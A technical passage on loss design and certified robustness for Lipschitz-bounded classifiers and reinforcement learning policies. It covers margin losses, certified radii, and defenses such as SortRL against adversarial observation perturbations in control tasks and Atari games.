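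When both classes have equal weight, the 1-Lipschitz function f with the highest average y·f is called the Wasserstein classifier. It is named after the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that the inputs of one class would have to move to match the distribution of the other. The largest possible average of y·f is half this distance. Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator, train the same function to tell generated images from real ones.

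This classifier can be wrong almost half the time even if the classes do not overlap. In the paper's construction, 20 inputs of class A lie on a line at 0, 4, 8, …, 76, and 20 inputs of class B lie at 3, 7, 11, …, 79. Each A is three units from the next B, and each B is one unit from the next A. A high score means class B.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is 3, because the optimal transport plan moves each A to the B on its right, 3 units away. To reach the maximum average, the score must rise by 3 from each A to that B. It can then fall by at most 1 before the next A, so each A scores at least 2 more than the A before it. If the score falls as steeply as allowed, the A's score 0, 2, 4, …, 38 and the B's score 3, 5, 7, …, 41.

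With a threshold of 2.5, the classifier gets all 20 B's right but only the first two A's, so 22 of the 40 inputs (55%) are correct. No other threshold does better. The paper gives the limit as 52.5%, but that holds only for solutions whose score never falls between a B and the next A. The difference doesn't change the conclusion, because with 1,000 pairs instead of 20 the best accuracy is 50.1%.

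A signed distance function, which is also 1-Lipschitz, classifies all 40 inputs correctly. Its certified radius is 1.5 for the two inputs at the ends of the line and 0.5 for the other 38. This gives an average of 0.55, while the Wasserstein classifier's average is nearly three times as high, at 1.5. At the threshold of 2.5, the last B has a certified radius of 38.5, and the A next to it is on the wrong side by 35.5. Together they add 3 to the sum used for the average, even though the A is badly misclassified.

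Real images are unlikely to alternate so neatly, but the example rules out using the average margin as the only training objective, because the average can be high even when the classifier gets many images wrong.

### HKR as a compromise

The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss, or HKR, keeps the reward for a larger average margin and adds a penalty for inputs that fall short of a target m. Mathieu Serrurier and co-workers introduced it in 2021. For a binary classifier,

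loss = −y·f + α · max(0, m − y·f).

An input below the target gets a push of 1 + α, and an input above it gets a push of 1. With α = 10, an input below the target has 11 times the influence of one above it. Setting α to zero gives the Wasserstein classifier, and a very large α gives the hinge loss.

In the example on the line, let m = 0.5 and α = 1. The signed distance function meets the target everywhere, so its loss is −0.55. The Wasserstein function has a loss of 3.0 even with its threshold in the middle of the line, where the errors are as small as possible. So a modest α is enough to reverse the ranking here.

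Like certificate regularization, HKR keeps enlarging margins that have already reached the target. *Pay attention to your loss* varied the settings of cross-entropy, hinge and HKR on CIFAR-10, using networks with 0.4 million parameters. For each loss, changing the settings could move the network between high clean accuracy and high robustness.

### Choosing the temperature through slack

Losch and colleagues derive the temperature from the target radius. Their calibrated loss divides the score by the current Lipschitz bound K, so that the result has a slope of at most 1 and measures distance in the input space. In the binary case, the loss is

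loss = log(1 + e^((ε − y·f/K)/σ)), with σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

This is offset cross-entropy with an offset of ε and a temperature of σ. The user chooses the slack p, which sets how lightly the loss penalizes inputs that fall short of the target. A small p gives a low temperature and a sharp transition between large and small loss. A larger p raises the temperature and makes the learned function smoother.

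The printed formula fails at p = 0.5, where σ becomes infinite, yet the experiments use values of p up to 0.8. The experiments probably used p/2 in place of p, because the reported Lipschitz constants fit that version. For example, with a radius of 0.5 and p = 0.01, it gives the published constant, 1/σ = 10.6. The multiclass version also doubles the offset, so the push is at half strength at twice the target radius.

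Dividing by K corrects a problem in GloRo and similar losses. As training lowers the Lipschitz constant, the scores span a narrower range, but the width of the logistic curve stays the same, so many inputs remain on its sloping part, inside the intended margin. The calibrated loss narrows the curve along with the scores, so K can be large. On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way had a Lipschitz bound of 709, compared with 15.8 for the same architecture under GloRo, and its CRA was 2.9 points higher.

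The benefit is easiest to see on two interlocking crescents of points with a gap of 0.3 between them. With a slack of 10⁻¹², the calibrated loss certified every point at a radius of 0.15. GloRo produced a boundary that was too smooth and left some points uncertified. Losch and colleagues also tried 1-Lipschitz SOC networks of different depths, and none certified more than 90% of the points.

For images, they chose the radius and slack so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of the original method:

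| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | GloRo | 77.4% | 59.6% | 24.8% |
| | Calibrated | 77.6% | 61.4% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-100, CPL layers | Original | 47.8% | 33.4% | 12.6% |
| | Calibrated | 47.9% | 36.3% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL layers | Original | 73.3% | 65.8% | 51.3% |
| | Calibrated | 73.0% | 65.5% | 51.0% |

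The CPL network gained 8.9 points at the larger radius without losing clean accuracy, so the architecture could do much better than its original settings allowed. The SLL network gained nothing because its original loss already had an offset and a temperature, and its constant was fixed, which left nothing to calibrate. These results suggest that the improvement comes from matching the loss to the scale of the scores, not from any special property of the new formula.

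Varying the slack p moves a network along the trade-off between clean accuracy and CRA. On CIFAR-10, raising p from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 68%, while CRA peaked at 61.9% at p = 0.4. The radius and the slack also interact. On Tiny-ImageNet, a training radius of 0.5 with a slack of 0.05 gave a clean accuracy of 37.1% and a CRA of 25.7% at 36/255. Raising the radius to 0.75 and cutting the slack to 0.005 increased these to 37.5% and 26.0%. The gains are small, but they show that a larger training radius need not reduce accuracy if the temperature falls at the same time.

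### Letting calibration choose the constant

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it assigns its predictions a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, uses calibration to find the Lipschitz limit automatically.

LiST sets aside 10% of the training data. After each pass through the rest, it finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on the reserved data, and then updates the limit:

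L_new = L / T.

If the network is overconfident, T is greater than 1 and the limit falls. For example, a T of 1.25 lowers a limit of 40 to 32. If the network is underconfident, the limit rises. The limit rises quickly early in training, because an untrained network has low confidence in all its predictions, and later falls and settles. This stage of training ends once the limit has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 passes. The method then fixes the limit and trains on all the data, including the reserved part.

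On CIFAR-10, the limit settled at about 35 for this architecture, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. The simpler approach of training a 1-Lipschitz network and calibrating it afterwards gave a best scaling factor of only 1.85, because a network trained under such a tight limit learns a different and much less accurate function.

The calibrated network had a clean accuracy of 86.6%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Its CRA at 36/255 was 34.5%, far below the 62.1% of the network with a fixed limit of 4. A second experiment, apparently with the same settings, gave only 25.8%, so the CRA figure is uncertain. By either figure, calibration selects an accurate network with weak certificates, which is unsurprising because the criterion only compares confidence with accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

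To get larger certificates, Chiron and colleagues add an offset. With an offset of 3, LiST reached a CRA of 63.1% and a clean accuracy of 76.9%, with a calibration error of only 1.2%. The network with a fixed limit of 4 had nearly the same accuracy and CRA, but its confidence was 13.5 points too low on average. LiST is therefore useful if the probabilities matter as well as the decisions. It also reduces two settings to one, though the user still has to decide how much robustness to ask for.

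### Limits on the margin

#### Distance between classes

Suppose a classifier correctly labels two inputs of different classes that are a distance d apart. Their robust radii can add up to at most d, because otherwise some point between them would be within both radii and the classifier would have to assign it to both classes. The same limit applies to certified radii, which are never larger than robust radii.

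Two correctly classified images from different classes that are 0.4 apart cannot both have a certified radius of 0.25, though one could have 0.3 if the other had 0.1 or less. Half the smallest distance between classes is therefore the largest radius at which any classifier can be correct and robust on every input. Near-duplicates with different labels make this radius almost zero, and a loss that penalizes small margins on both will keep pushing the classifier in opposite directions.

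#### Capacity

The distance between classes limits pairs of inputs, while a network's capacity limits the margins across a whole dataset. Lai and colleagues base this second limit, the motive for their annealing loss, on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. Their margin loss has a slope of at most 1/τ, where τ is a margin width and not a temperature. With probability 1 − δ, its average over n training inputs is at least

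prediction error − 2 · complexity − 3 · √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

If the complexity is small and the network still makes errors on new data, the average margin loss on the training data cannot be close to zero. The complexity is at most L/τ times the average length of the inputs, where L is the Lipschitz constant and τ is the margin, so a smaller L or a larger τ makes the loss harder to reduce.

This formula supports the reasoning of Lai and colleagues, but it gives no usable number. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has a length of about 28. With L = 1 and τ = 0.2, the bound on the complexity is about 140, even though the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. Lai and colleagues add that large datasets tighten the bound, but the bound they print depends on the average length of the inputs and does not shrink as the number of inputs grows. Finding how large an offset is too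 large therefore requires an experiment.

#### Training data

A network may have large margins on its training images but not on new ones. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that robust learning can require far more data than accurate learning. For any number of training examples, they construct a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

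With 50,000 training examples, each input in the construction has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign gives the label. A classifier that uses the last coordinate is always right, but a small perturbation can set that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, which covers about 4.2 million combinations. At most 1.2% of them appear in the training data, and the classifier can only guess the labels of the rest.

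Real datasets don't follow arbitrary rules, but Prach and Lampert find a milder version of the problem in images. Images vary very little along some directions in the input space, yet ordinary classifiers that use only these directions are still highly accurate. Robust classifiers cannot rely on such small differences. Prach and Lampert also find that robust architectures can fit the training data robustly, and can generalize well if robustness is not required, but that doing both is difficult. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust performance depended mainly on the amount of training data.

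Lai and colleagues added four million generated images to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10, which raised the CRA of an existing network design from 69.8% to 78.1% at 36/255, and from 42.9% to 53.1% at 108/255. These gains are several times larger than those from most changes to the loss, but at the smaller radius they amount to only about 1.3 points per doubling of the data. Real photographs might help more than generated ones.

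The best temperature also depends on the amount of data. In *Pay attention to your loss*, networks trained on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10 needed more examples at low temperatures to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. LiST in effect raises the temperature when there is less data. Its limit fell from 35 with 50,000 images to 16 with 10,000 and 5 with 1,000, which corresponds to raising the temperature from 0.03 to 0.19.

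### From a target radius to an offset and a temperature

For a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant L and a target l2 radius ε, the following procedure gives reasonable starting values and a way to improve them.

1. Convert ε to the units of the network's input. Training code often divides pixel values by their standard deviation. If that is 0.2, all distances grow fivefold and a radius of 0.14 becomes 0.71. Skip this step if L already includes the division.

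2. Measure the distances between training inputs of different classes. No classifier can certify both members of a pair closer than 2ε. If there are many such pairs, check their labels or choose a smaller radius.

3. Compute the required margin, √2·L·ε, and set the offset about 25% above it. This reserve allows for smaller margins on new inputs. Prach and Lampert use an offset of 0.25 for a radius of 36/255, where the required margin is 0.20.

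4. Start with a temperature equal to the offset, as they do. With two classes, an input on the decision boundary then gets a push of 0.73, and an input whose margin is twice the offset gets 0.27. To reduce the second figure to some other value q, set the temperature to the offset divided by log((1 − q)/q). With an offset of 0.25 and a q of 0.05, this gives 0.085.

5. Train again at half and at twice this temperature, and compare clean accuracy and CRA at ε on validation data. Continue in whichever direction improves both. Once one improves only at the expense of the other, the choice depends on what the application needs.

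6. Compare the CRA on training and validation data. If both are low, the network is not fitting the data, and a lower temperature or a larger network may help. If only the validation figure is low, more data is the most promising remedy, followed by a higher temperature.

7. If clean accuracy is acceptable but the radii are too small, raise the offset and lower the temperature together, as in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment.

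For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 0.5, the required margin is 0.71, so the offset and temperature would both start at about 0.88. If L can change during training, the loss should first divide the scores by the current bound. This makes the constant in step 3 equal to 1 and gives the temperature a real effect.

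## What an action margin guarantees for a control policy

A policy that scores a finite list of actions works like a classifier, so the margin gives a certified radius for each of its decisions. Unlike a classifier's predictions, however, the policy's actions affect the situations that follow, so a guarantee for each decision does not automatically extend to the whole task.

### Altered observations, unaltered states

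The standard model of a control task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

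*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an adversary to this model. At each step, the adversary replaces the observed state with another from a permitted set, usually all states within a distance ε of the true state. The agent chooses its action from the altered observation, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state. In the paper's example, a car may drive into a wall because a GPS error makes it misjudge its own location. The adversary can represent an attacker or the worst possible sensor error.

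A three-state example from the same paper shows how much harm this can do. The states form a circle, and the agent can stay where it is or move on to the next state. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. Without an adversary, the best policy moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, which gives a return of 100 at γ = 0.99. An adversary that can report any state to the agent reduces this return to zero. It reports state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so the agent stays, and it reports state 1 everywhere else, so the agent moves on. A policy that ignores the observation and picks each action with equal probability earns an average of 50 with or without the adversary.

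In an ordinary Markov decision process of this kind, one policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no such policy when there is an adversary. In the example, always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. Any policy that sometimes moves on from state 1 lets the adversary reduce the return from the other two. Robustness can therefore require choosing which starting states to perform well from.

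### The robust radius of a policy

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, define a policy's robust radius at a state as the l-infinity distance to the nearest observation at which the policy chooses a different action. They compute the action scores with SortNet, the architecture with an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1. As with classifiers, this gives

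robust radius ≥ action margin / 2.

A margin above 2ε therefore keeps the action fixed under every perturbation of size up to ε. At exactly 2ε, the two best scores could tie, and the action would depend on how the policy breaks ties. In a video game with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation limit of 5/255 requires a margin above 10/255, or about 0.039. The certificate covers every perturbation within the limit, so it also holds against an adversary that watches the agent and adapts.

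The certificate still works in operation, when the agent has only the altered observation. If the margin at that observation exceeds 2ε, the policy takes the same action at every observation within ε of it, including the true state. A monitor can therefore check each decision as the policy makes it. However, the adversary can reduce the measured margin by up to 2ε, so the true state needs a margin above 4ε, about 0.078 in the video game, for the check to pass under every permitted perturbation.

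### From one action to the return

If the adversary cannot change the action at some step, it cannot change the reward or the probabilities of the next state. If this holds at every state the policy can reach without an attack, the attacked agent never leaves those states and keeps its full return. Nie and colleagues use this to avoid the NP-hard search for the worst adversary. They maximize the ordinary return and require a margin of at least 2ε at every state.

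Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss when the adversary can influence the actions. Their bound uses the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, give a simple form for rewards between 0 and R_max:

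lost return ≤ D · R_max/(1 − γ)².

Here D is the largest total variation distance that a permitted perturbation can cause at any state. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the adversary can act at every step, and the other because a single changed action can affect all later rewards. At γ = 0.99, the two factors multiply to 10,000.

The bound is most useful for policies that choose actions at random, since small perturbations change their action probabilities only slightly. Suppose a policy draws its action from the softmax of scores with an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1. The log-odds of any set of actions can change by at most 2ε, and the logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so D is at most ε/2. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 20 out of a possible 100 at ε = 1/255, but only at most 98 at 5/255. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1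 makes the policy less random, but increases the bound on D in inverse proportion to the temperature.

For a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, the total variation distance is either 0 or 1. If the adversary can change the action at even one state, D is 1 and the bound is 10,000, which is useless when the return cannot exceed 100.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) replaces the maximum over all states with an average over the states that the policy visits without an attack, weighting earlier visits more. For a highest-score policy, this average is the weighted share of visits at which the adversary can change the action. With the constant above, a share of 0.1% limits the loss to 10 out of 100, but a share of 1% allows a loss of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

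### When most decisions have certificates

Zhang and colleagues report the action certification rate (ACR), the share of a policy's decisions in a run that no perturbation of a stated size can change. The same ACR can go with very different losses in reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and earns 1 for every step until it crashes, up to 1,000 steps. An ACR of 99% over a full run leaves ten decisions uncertified. If the first comes at step 50 and the wrong action causes a crash, the agent earns about 50 instead of 1,000. If both actions are safe at all ten steps, it may lose nothing.

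A changed action can also take the agent to states it would never have visited otherwise, and an ACR measured on unattacked runs gives no information about decisions in those states. To find the worst return exactly, a tester would have to follow every action the adversary could cause. Zhang and colleagues point out that this takes m^n runs for n uncertified steps with m possible actions at each. With three actions, ten steps take 59,049 runs and twenty steps take about 3.5 billion. The number can be higher because the new runs may contain further uncertified steps.

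Even with a high ACR, most episodes can contain at least one decision without a certificate. If each decision independently had a 0.1% chance of lacking a certificate, only 37% of 1,000-step episodes would be certified throughout. Raising this to 90% would require an ACR of about 99.99%. In practice, the decisions with small certified radii are not independent. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that certified radii in the video game Pong rise and fall periodically, so similar low points probably recur in every game.

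A policy with a low ACR isn't necessarily easy to defeat. In the Pong experiments of Nie and colleagues, one policy had certificates for only 75.5% of its decisions at 1/255 but kept a perfect score under the attacks tried at that size. Another had certificates for all its decisions at 1/255 but lost almost every point under attacks of size 5/255, which those certificates did not cover.

Even an ACR of 100% applies only to the episodes the testers ran. Zhang and colleagues note that they cannot check every random starting condition. If every decision is certified in 50 independently started episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of new episodes with an uncertified decision is still about 6%.

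For some tasks, complete certification is impossible. As with images of different classes, two observations less than 2ε apart cannot both have certificates at radius ε if they lead to different actions. A controller that reads its sensors many times a second often receives successive observations this close together, and whenever it switches action between them, at least one of the decisions lacks a certificate. This problem is largely absent from video games in the l-infinity norm, because a moving ball usually changes some pixels by much more than 10/255 between frames.

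### Certifying the return directly

A policy can also have a guaranteed return without a guarantee for each action. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy acts on it. The paper's certificate guarantees that the total reward stays above a threshold even if an adaptive adversary changes some of the actions.

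Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, state the underlying formula. Suppose the noisy policy reaches a return of at least C with probability p when nobody attacks it. Under attack, the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The number τ limits the l2 size of all the perturbations in an episode taken together. If p is 95% and τ equals σ, the guaranteed probability is 74%.

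Because τ covers the whole episode, the perturbation allowed at each step shrinks as the episode gets longer. With τ = 0.2, an adversary that spreads its perturbations evenly over 1,000 steps can use an l2 size of 0.0063 at each one. A margin certificate allows the full ε at every step. Wang and colleagues also report that the smoothing noise substantially lowers the return they can certify, and that this return falls rapidly toward zero as τ increases.

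### Score gaps and value gaps

Many policies for finite action sets choose among estimated Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation defines it:

Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ · (expected highest Q-value in the next state).

For a network that picks the action with the highest Q-value, the gap between its two highest Q-values is an action margin. But the task's rewards and dynamics determine the correct gap, so training cannot widen the gap beyond that without making the Q-values wrong.

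Suppose a robot is 20 steps from a goal that is worth 1. With γ = 0.99, heading straight for the goal has a Q-value of 0.99^20, or 0.818. Waiting one step first has a Q-value of 0.99^21, or 0.810. The gap is 0.008, about a fifth of the 0.039 needed for a certificate at 5/255. Multiplying the rewards by five would make the gap large enough, but the correct Q-values would also change five times as fast with the observation, so a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 might be unable to represent them.

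When the value gap is small, a single mistake reduces the return only slightly. One wasted step lowers the robot's return by 0.008, although 20 of them lower it from 0.82 to 0.67. The value gap measures how much return is lost when an action changes, while the score gap and the Lipschitz constant together limit how easily an adversary can cause that change.

The scores of a separate policy network do not have to equal expected returns, because only their order affects behavior. If turning left and turning right around an obstacle are equally good, an accurate value network has to score them equally, but a policy network can give left a large margin. The policy network still needs a boundary between the states where it turns left and those where it turns right, but it may be able to place that boundary in states the agent seldom visits.

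CROP uses Q-values to certify actions, so a small gap between the top two Q-values limits the certified radius. It averages the Q-values over noisy copies of the observation and rescales them to between 0 and 1. It then uses the two highest results in place of the class probabilities in the radius formula for randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and rescaled values of 0.60 and 0.59, the l2 radius is only 0.0013. More noise increases the factor σ/2 in that formula but tends to shrink the gap between the averaged values, so the best noise level depends on the task.

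Wang and colleagues encountered this conflict in training. Enlarging a Q-network's certified radius interferes with the Bellman equation, which can lead to overestimated Q-values and poor policies. They therefore use two networks. A reference network learns the Q-values in the usual way, and the policy network learns to choose the same actions while a separate loss term enlarges its radius.

### Continuous actions

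A policy that outputs a steering angle or a motor torque does not choose from a list of actions, so there is no runner-up action. Almost any change in the observation changes the output slightly, so a certificate cannot guarantee an identical action unless the policy is constant near that observation. But if the policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a perturbation of size ε changes the action by at most L·ε.

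*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested this on a pendulum that a motor must swing upright and balance. The motor's torque lies between −1 and 1 newton-meters, and the best policy switches abruptly between pushing one way and the other. Near a switch, a tiny measurement error can reverse the torque, a change of 2 newton-meters. With a Lipschitz bound of 4, an attack of l2 size 0.11 can change the torque by at most 0.44 newton-meters.

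In unperturbed runs, the bounded policy scored −157, almost as good as the unbounded policy's −153. Under attacks of size 0.11, the unbounded policy could not keep the pendulum upright, while with the bounded policy the pendulum only wobbled slightly. The bounded policy also kept working despite a 0.1-second measurement delay that made the unbounded one fail. A tighter bound of 3 made control worse, probably because no policy that smooth performs well on this task.

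The limit of 0.44 doesn't itself prove that the pendulum stays up, because that depends on how the pendulum responds to the changed torque. For policies that output one definite action, the behavior-cloning paper by Wu and colleagues gives a bound that takes the environment into account:

lost return ≤ L·ε · (L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ).

L_r limits how much the reward changes per unit change in the action, and L_P does the same for the next-state distribution, measured in total variation distance. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, L = 1, ε = 0.01 and L_r = L_P = 0.1, the loss is at most 10 out of 100.

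The formula needs some randomness in the environment. If the dynamics are deterministic, even a slightly different action normally leads to a different next state. The total variation distance is then 1 however small the change in action, so L_P is infinite. The formula therefore doesn't apply to MuJoCo, the deterministic physics simulator that Wu and colleagues used for most of their experiments. A bound based on the distance between the next states would avoid this problem, but it would be very weak for unstable systems such as walking robots, where a small deviation can grow into a fall.

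## Training a control policy to keep a large action margin

A classifier learns from labeled examples, so its loss can penalize a small margin for the correct label from the start. A reinforcement learning agent has to find good actions by trial and error, and training it for large margins early on may strengthen its preference for actions that later turn out to be wrong. Several methods therefore train one network to learn the task and another to make the same decisions with a larger margin.

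### Early margin penalties

The first defenses added attacked observations to the training data of a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates each action's Q-value and takes the action with the highest. Zhang and colleagues report that one such attempt raised the score under attack in Pong from −21 to only −5, on a scale from −21 to 21.

Their own method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the Q-learning loss. The method uses a convex relaxation to bound how far any permitted perturbation could raise a competing action's Q-value relative to the best action's. The penalty affects training until the best action keeps a small lead even in this worst case. RADIAL, which Tuomas Oikarinen and co-workers introduced in 2021, also builds its training loss from bounds on the network's outputs. Both methods use ordinary networks with no built-in Lipschitz limit, so they must recompute these bounds throughout training.

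Marc Fischer and co-workers had already tried two networks in 2019 with RS-DQN, which used a Q-network to learn the task and trained a separate policy network with provable bounds. RS-DQN scored about 12,100 in the video game RoadRunner without any attack, while an ordinary DQN scored 43,390. Using separate networks therefore did not ensure that the robust one played well.

### How SortRL trains a policy

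Nie and colleagues kept the division of labor but used SortNet, the architecture with an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1, for the robust network. Their method, SortRL, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, the teacher, with any reinforcement learning algorithm and no adversary.
2. Let the teacher act in the unperturbed environment, and record each state s with the teacher's action a*. The control tasks used 50,000 such pairs and the video games 100,000.
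3. Train a SortNet student on these pairs with a loss that rewards both agreement with the teacher and a large action margin.
4. Gradually lower the weight on agreement during training, so that the margin counts for more.

#### The loss

The student's loss on each recorded pair is

loss = λ · (cross-entropy with label a*) + R(M),

where M is the score of the teacher's action minus the best competing score. With a threshold θ, the margin term is

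R(M) = −M if 0 ≤ M ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise.

The margin term applies only when M is between 0 and θ, where it pushes the margin up with a constant strength of 1. If M is negative, the student prefers a different action from the teacher, and only the cross-entropy acts. If M exceeds θ, the decision already has the margin it needs. The printed formula jumps from −θ to 0 at the threshold, but gradient descent uses only the slope. Adding θ to the loss between 0 and θ would give the usual hinge loss there without changing the gradient.

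λ starts high because the margin term leaves out states where the student disagrees with the teacher. An untrained student disagrees in many states, so the margin term has little to act on until the cross-entropy has taught the student which actions to choose. Lowering λ too far would leave any remaining mistakes with almost no correction.

A certificate at radius ε requires a margin of 2ε, so Nie and colleagues set θ = 2ε in the control tasks, where ε is the largest perturbation the policy should resist. In the video games they set θ = 2.2ε, which is 10% more than the certificate requires. For ε = 5/255, this gives θ = 0.043.

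#### A learnable scale

Margins this small are a problem for cross-entropy. In a game with three actions, a lead of 0.04 over the other two, if they are tied, gives the best action a softmax probability of only 34%. The loss would be almost as high as for a random guess, even though the decision is correct and its margin is adequate.

Nie and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a learnable number μ, which starts at 1, before computing the cross-entropy. If μ rises to 100, the probability in the example becomes 96%. μ is the inverse of the temperature and has no effect on which action the policy takes. The margin term uses the unscaled scores, so raising μ does not help the student meet the threshold.

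#### Why the student needs a teacher

SortNet does not train well with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each neuron returns a weighted sum of absolute values, so its output is never negative, and this bias accumulates from layer to layer. With 640 inputs per neuron and offsets drawn from a standard normal distribution, each layer initially adds roughly 3 to the typical output, which is much larger than the useful differences between observations.

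The remedy is to subtract the average output after each intermediate layer. Training estimates this average from the current batch, and the finished policy uses a stored running average. Subtracting a fixed number leaves all distances unchanged, so it doesn't raise the Lipschitz constant. Batch normalization, a common technique in deep learning, also divides by the standard deviation, which could raise it.

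A reliable average requires a stable set of observations. During reinforcement learning, the agent visits different states as its policy changes, so the average keeps drifting. Nie and colleagues turned to imitation because the teacher's recorded states don't change. However, training then enlarges the margin only at states the teacher visited.

#### Extra layers in the video games

For the control tasks, the student had five SortNet layers with 640 neurons each. For the games, Nie and colleagues used six layers of 1,280 neurons and added two ordinary linear layers to make the network more expressive. The linear layers can increase l-infinity distances, so SortNet alone no longer guarantees that a margin of 2ε is enough. If the weights of two actions in a final linear layer differ by a total of 3 in absolute value, a change of ε in every input to that layer can shrink the gap between the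 actions by 3ε.

To handle this, they used interval bound propagation, which computes the lowest and highest value each neuron can take and carries these ranges from layer to layer. But their formula for the action certification rate (ACR) counts every decision with a margin of at least 2ε and has no term for the linear layers. The game certificates are valid only if the margin in that formula already includes the interval bounds, or if the added layers don't increase distances.

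### Results in control tasks and games

The four control tasks were CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander. The teachers were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy network in small steps. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the observation in the direction that most increases the policy's loss and keeps the total change within ε. As Nie and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.02, the students' rewards generally fell much more slowly than the teachers', especially above 0.1. Without an attack, the students did slightly worse than their teachers in MountainCar and LunarLander. The experiment compared SortRL only with its teachers, not with other robust methods.

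The Atari experiments included such a comparison. The policies took single grayscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input, and a ten-step PGD attack altered every frame.

| Game | SortRL, no attack | SA-DQN at 5/255 | Best RADIAL version at 5/255 | SortRL at 5/255 | SortRL's ACR at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 27.7 | 29.1 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
| RoadRunner | 43,697 | 3,350 | 31,545 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
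| Pong | 21.0 | −19.8 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,324 | 1,130 | 1,183 | 1,318 | 99.69% |

The largest difference was in RoadRunner, where SortRL scored 30% more than the best earlier method in the comparison and only 6% less than it did without an attack. The quality of the teacher also seems to matter. A version labeled SortRL-RADIAL, apparently with a RADIAL policy as its teacher, scored 1,341 in BankHeist at 5/255.

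The two ProcGen games, Jumper and CoinRun, generate new levels automatically, so they also test how well a policy plays levels it has not seen. On new levels at 5/255, SortRL scored 4.65 in Jumper and 7.20 in CoinRun, while RADIAL scored 3.59 and 6.67. SortRL's scores are uncertain by about ±0.4, so the difference in CoinRun may be due to chance.

#### Stronger attacks

An appendix tests the Atari policies against a harder set of attacks, including PGD with 30 steps and faster gradient attacks from several random starting points. It also adds a strong competitor, BCL, a curriculum that gradually increases the size of the attacks during training. These are the RoadRunner scores:

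| Method | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 985 | 0 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 7,195 | 495 | 0 |
| BCL with RADIAL and adversarial training | 42,490 | 37,665 | 25,325 |
| SortRL | 39,924 | 35,297 | 32,433 |

BCL was ahead at 5/255 and 10/255, so SortRL's lead in the first comparison depended partly on the choice of competitors. At 15/255, SortRL was clearly better. The pattern was similar in Freeway, where the two methods were almost level at 10/255 and SortRL led by 27.2 to 21.2 at 20/255. In BankHeist, SortRL led at every perturbation size tested.

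The choice of attack greatly affected RADIAL-DQN's score but barely changed SortRL's. RADIAL-DQN scored 23,820 at 5/255 in the first comparison and 7,195 in this one, although the two figures may come from different trained networks.

### What the attack results leave open

SortRL's high rewards at 5/255, including the score of 40,905, were measured under particular attacks and are not guaranteed. The published certification rates apply only to 1/255. Certifying a decision at 5/255 requires a margin above 0.039, five times the margin required at 1/255. SortRL trains for a margin slightly above 0.039, so many decisions may well have it, but the paper doesn't report what share do.

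It would be more convincing if gradient attacks were known to work well on SortNet, but no published study seems to have settled this, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Each neuron in these networks gives its largest absolute value a weight of 0.7 and its tenth largest a weight of about 0.00001. The gradient therefore mainly reflects the few inputs that currently dominate, and it may not reveal pixels that would become important after a larger change. PGD partly compensates for this by using only the sign of each gradient component, so tiny components count as much as large ones.

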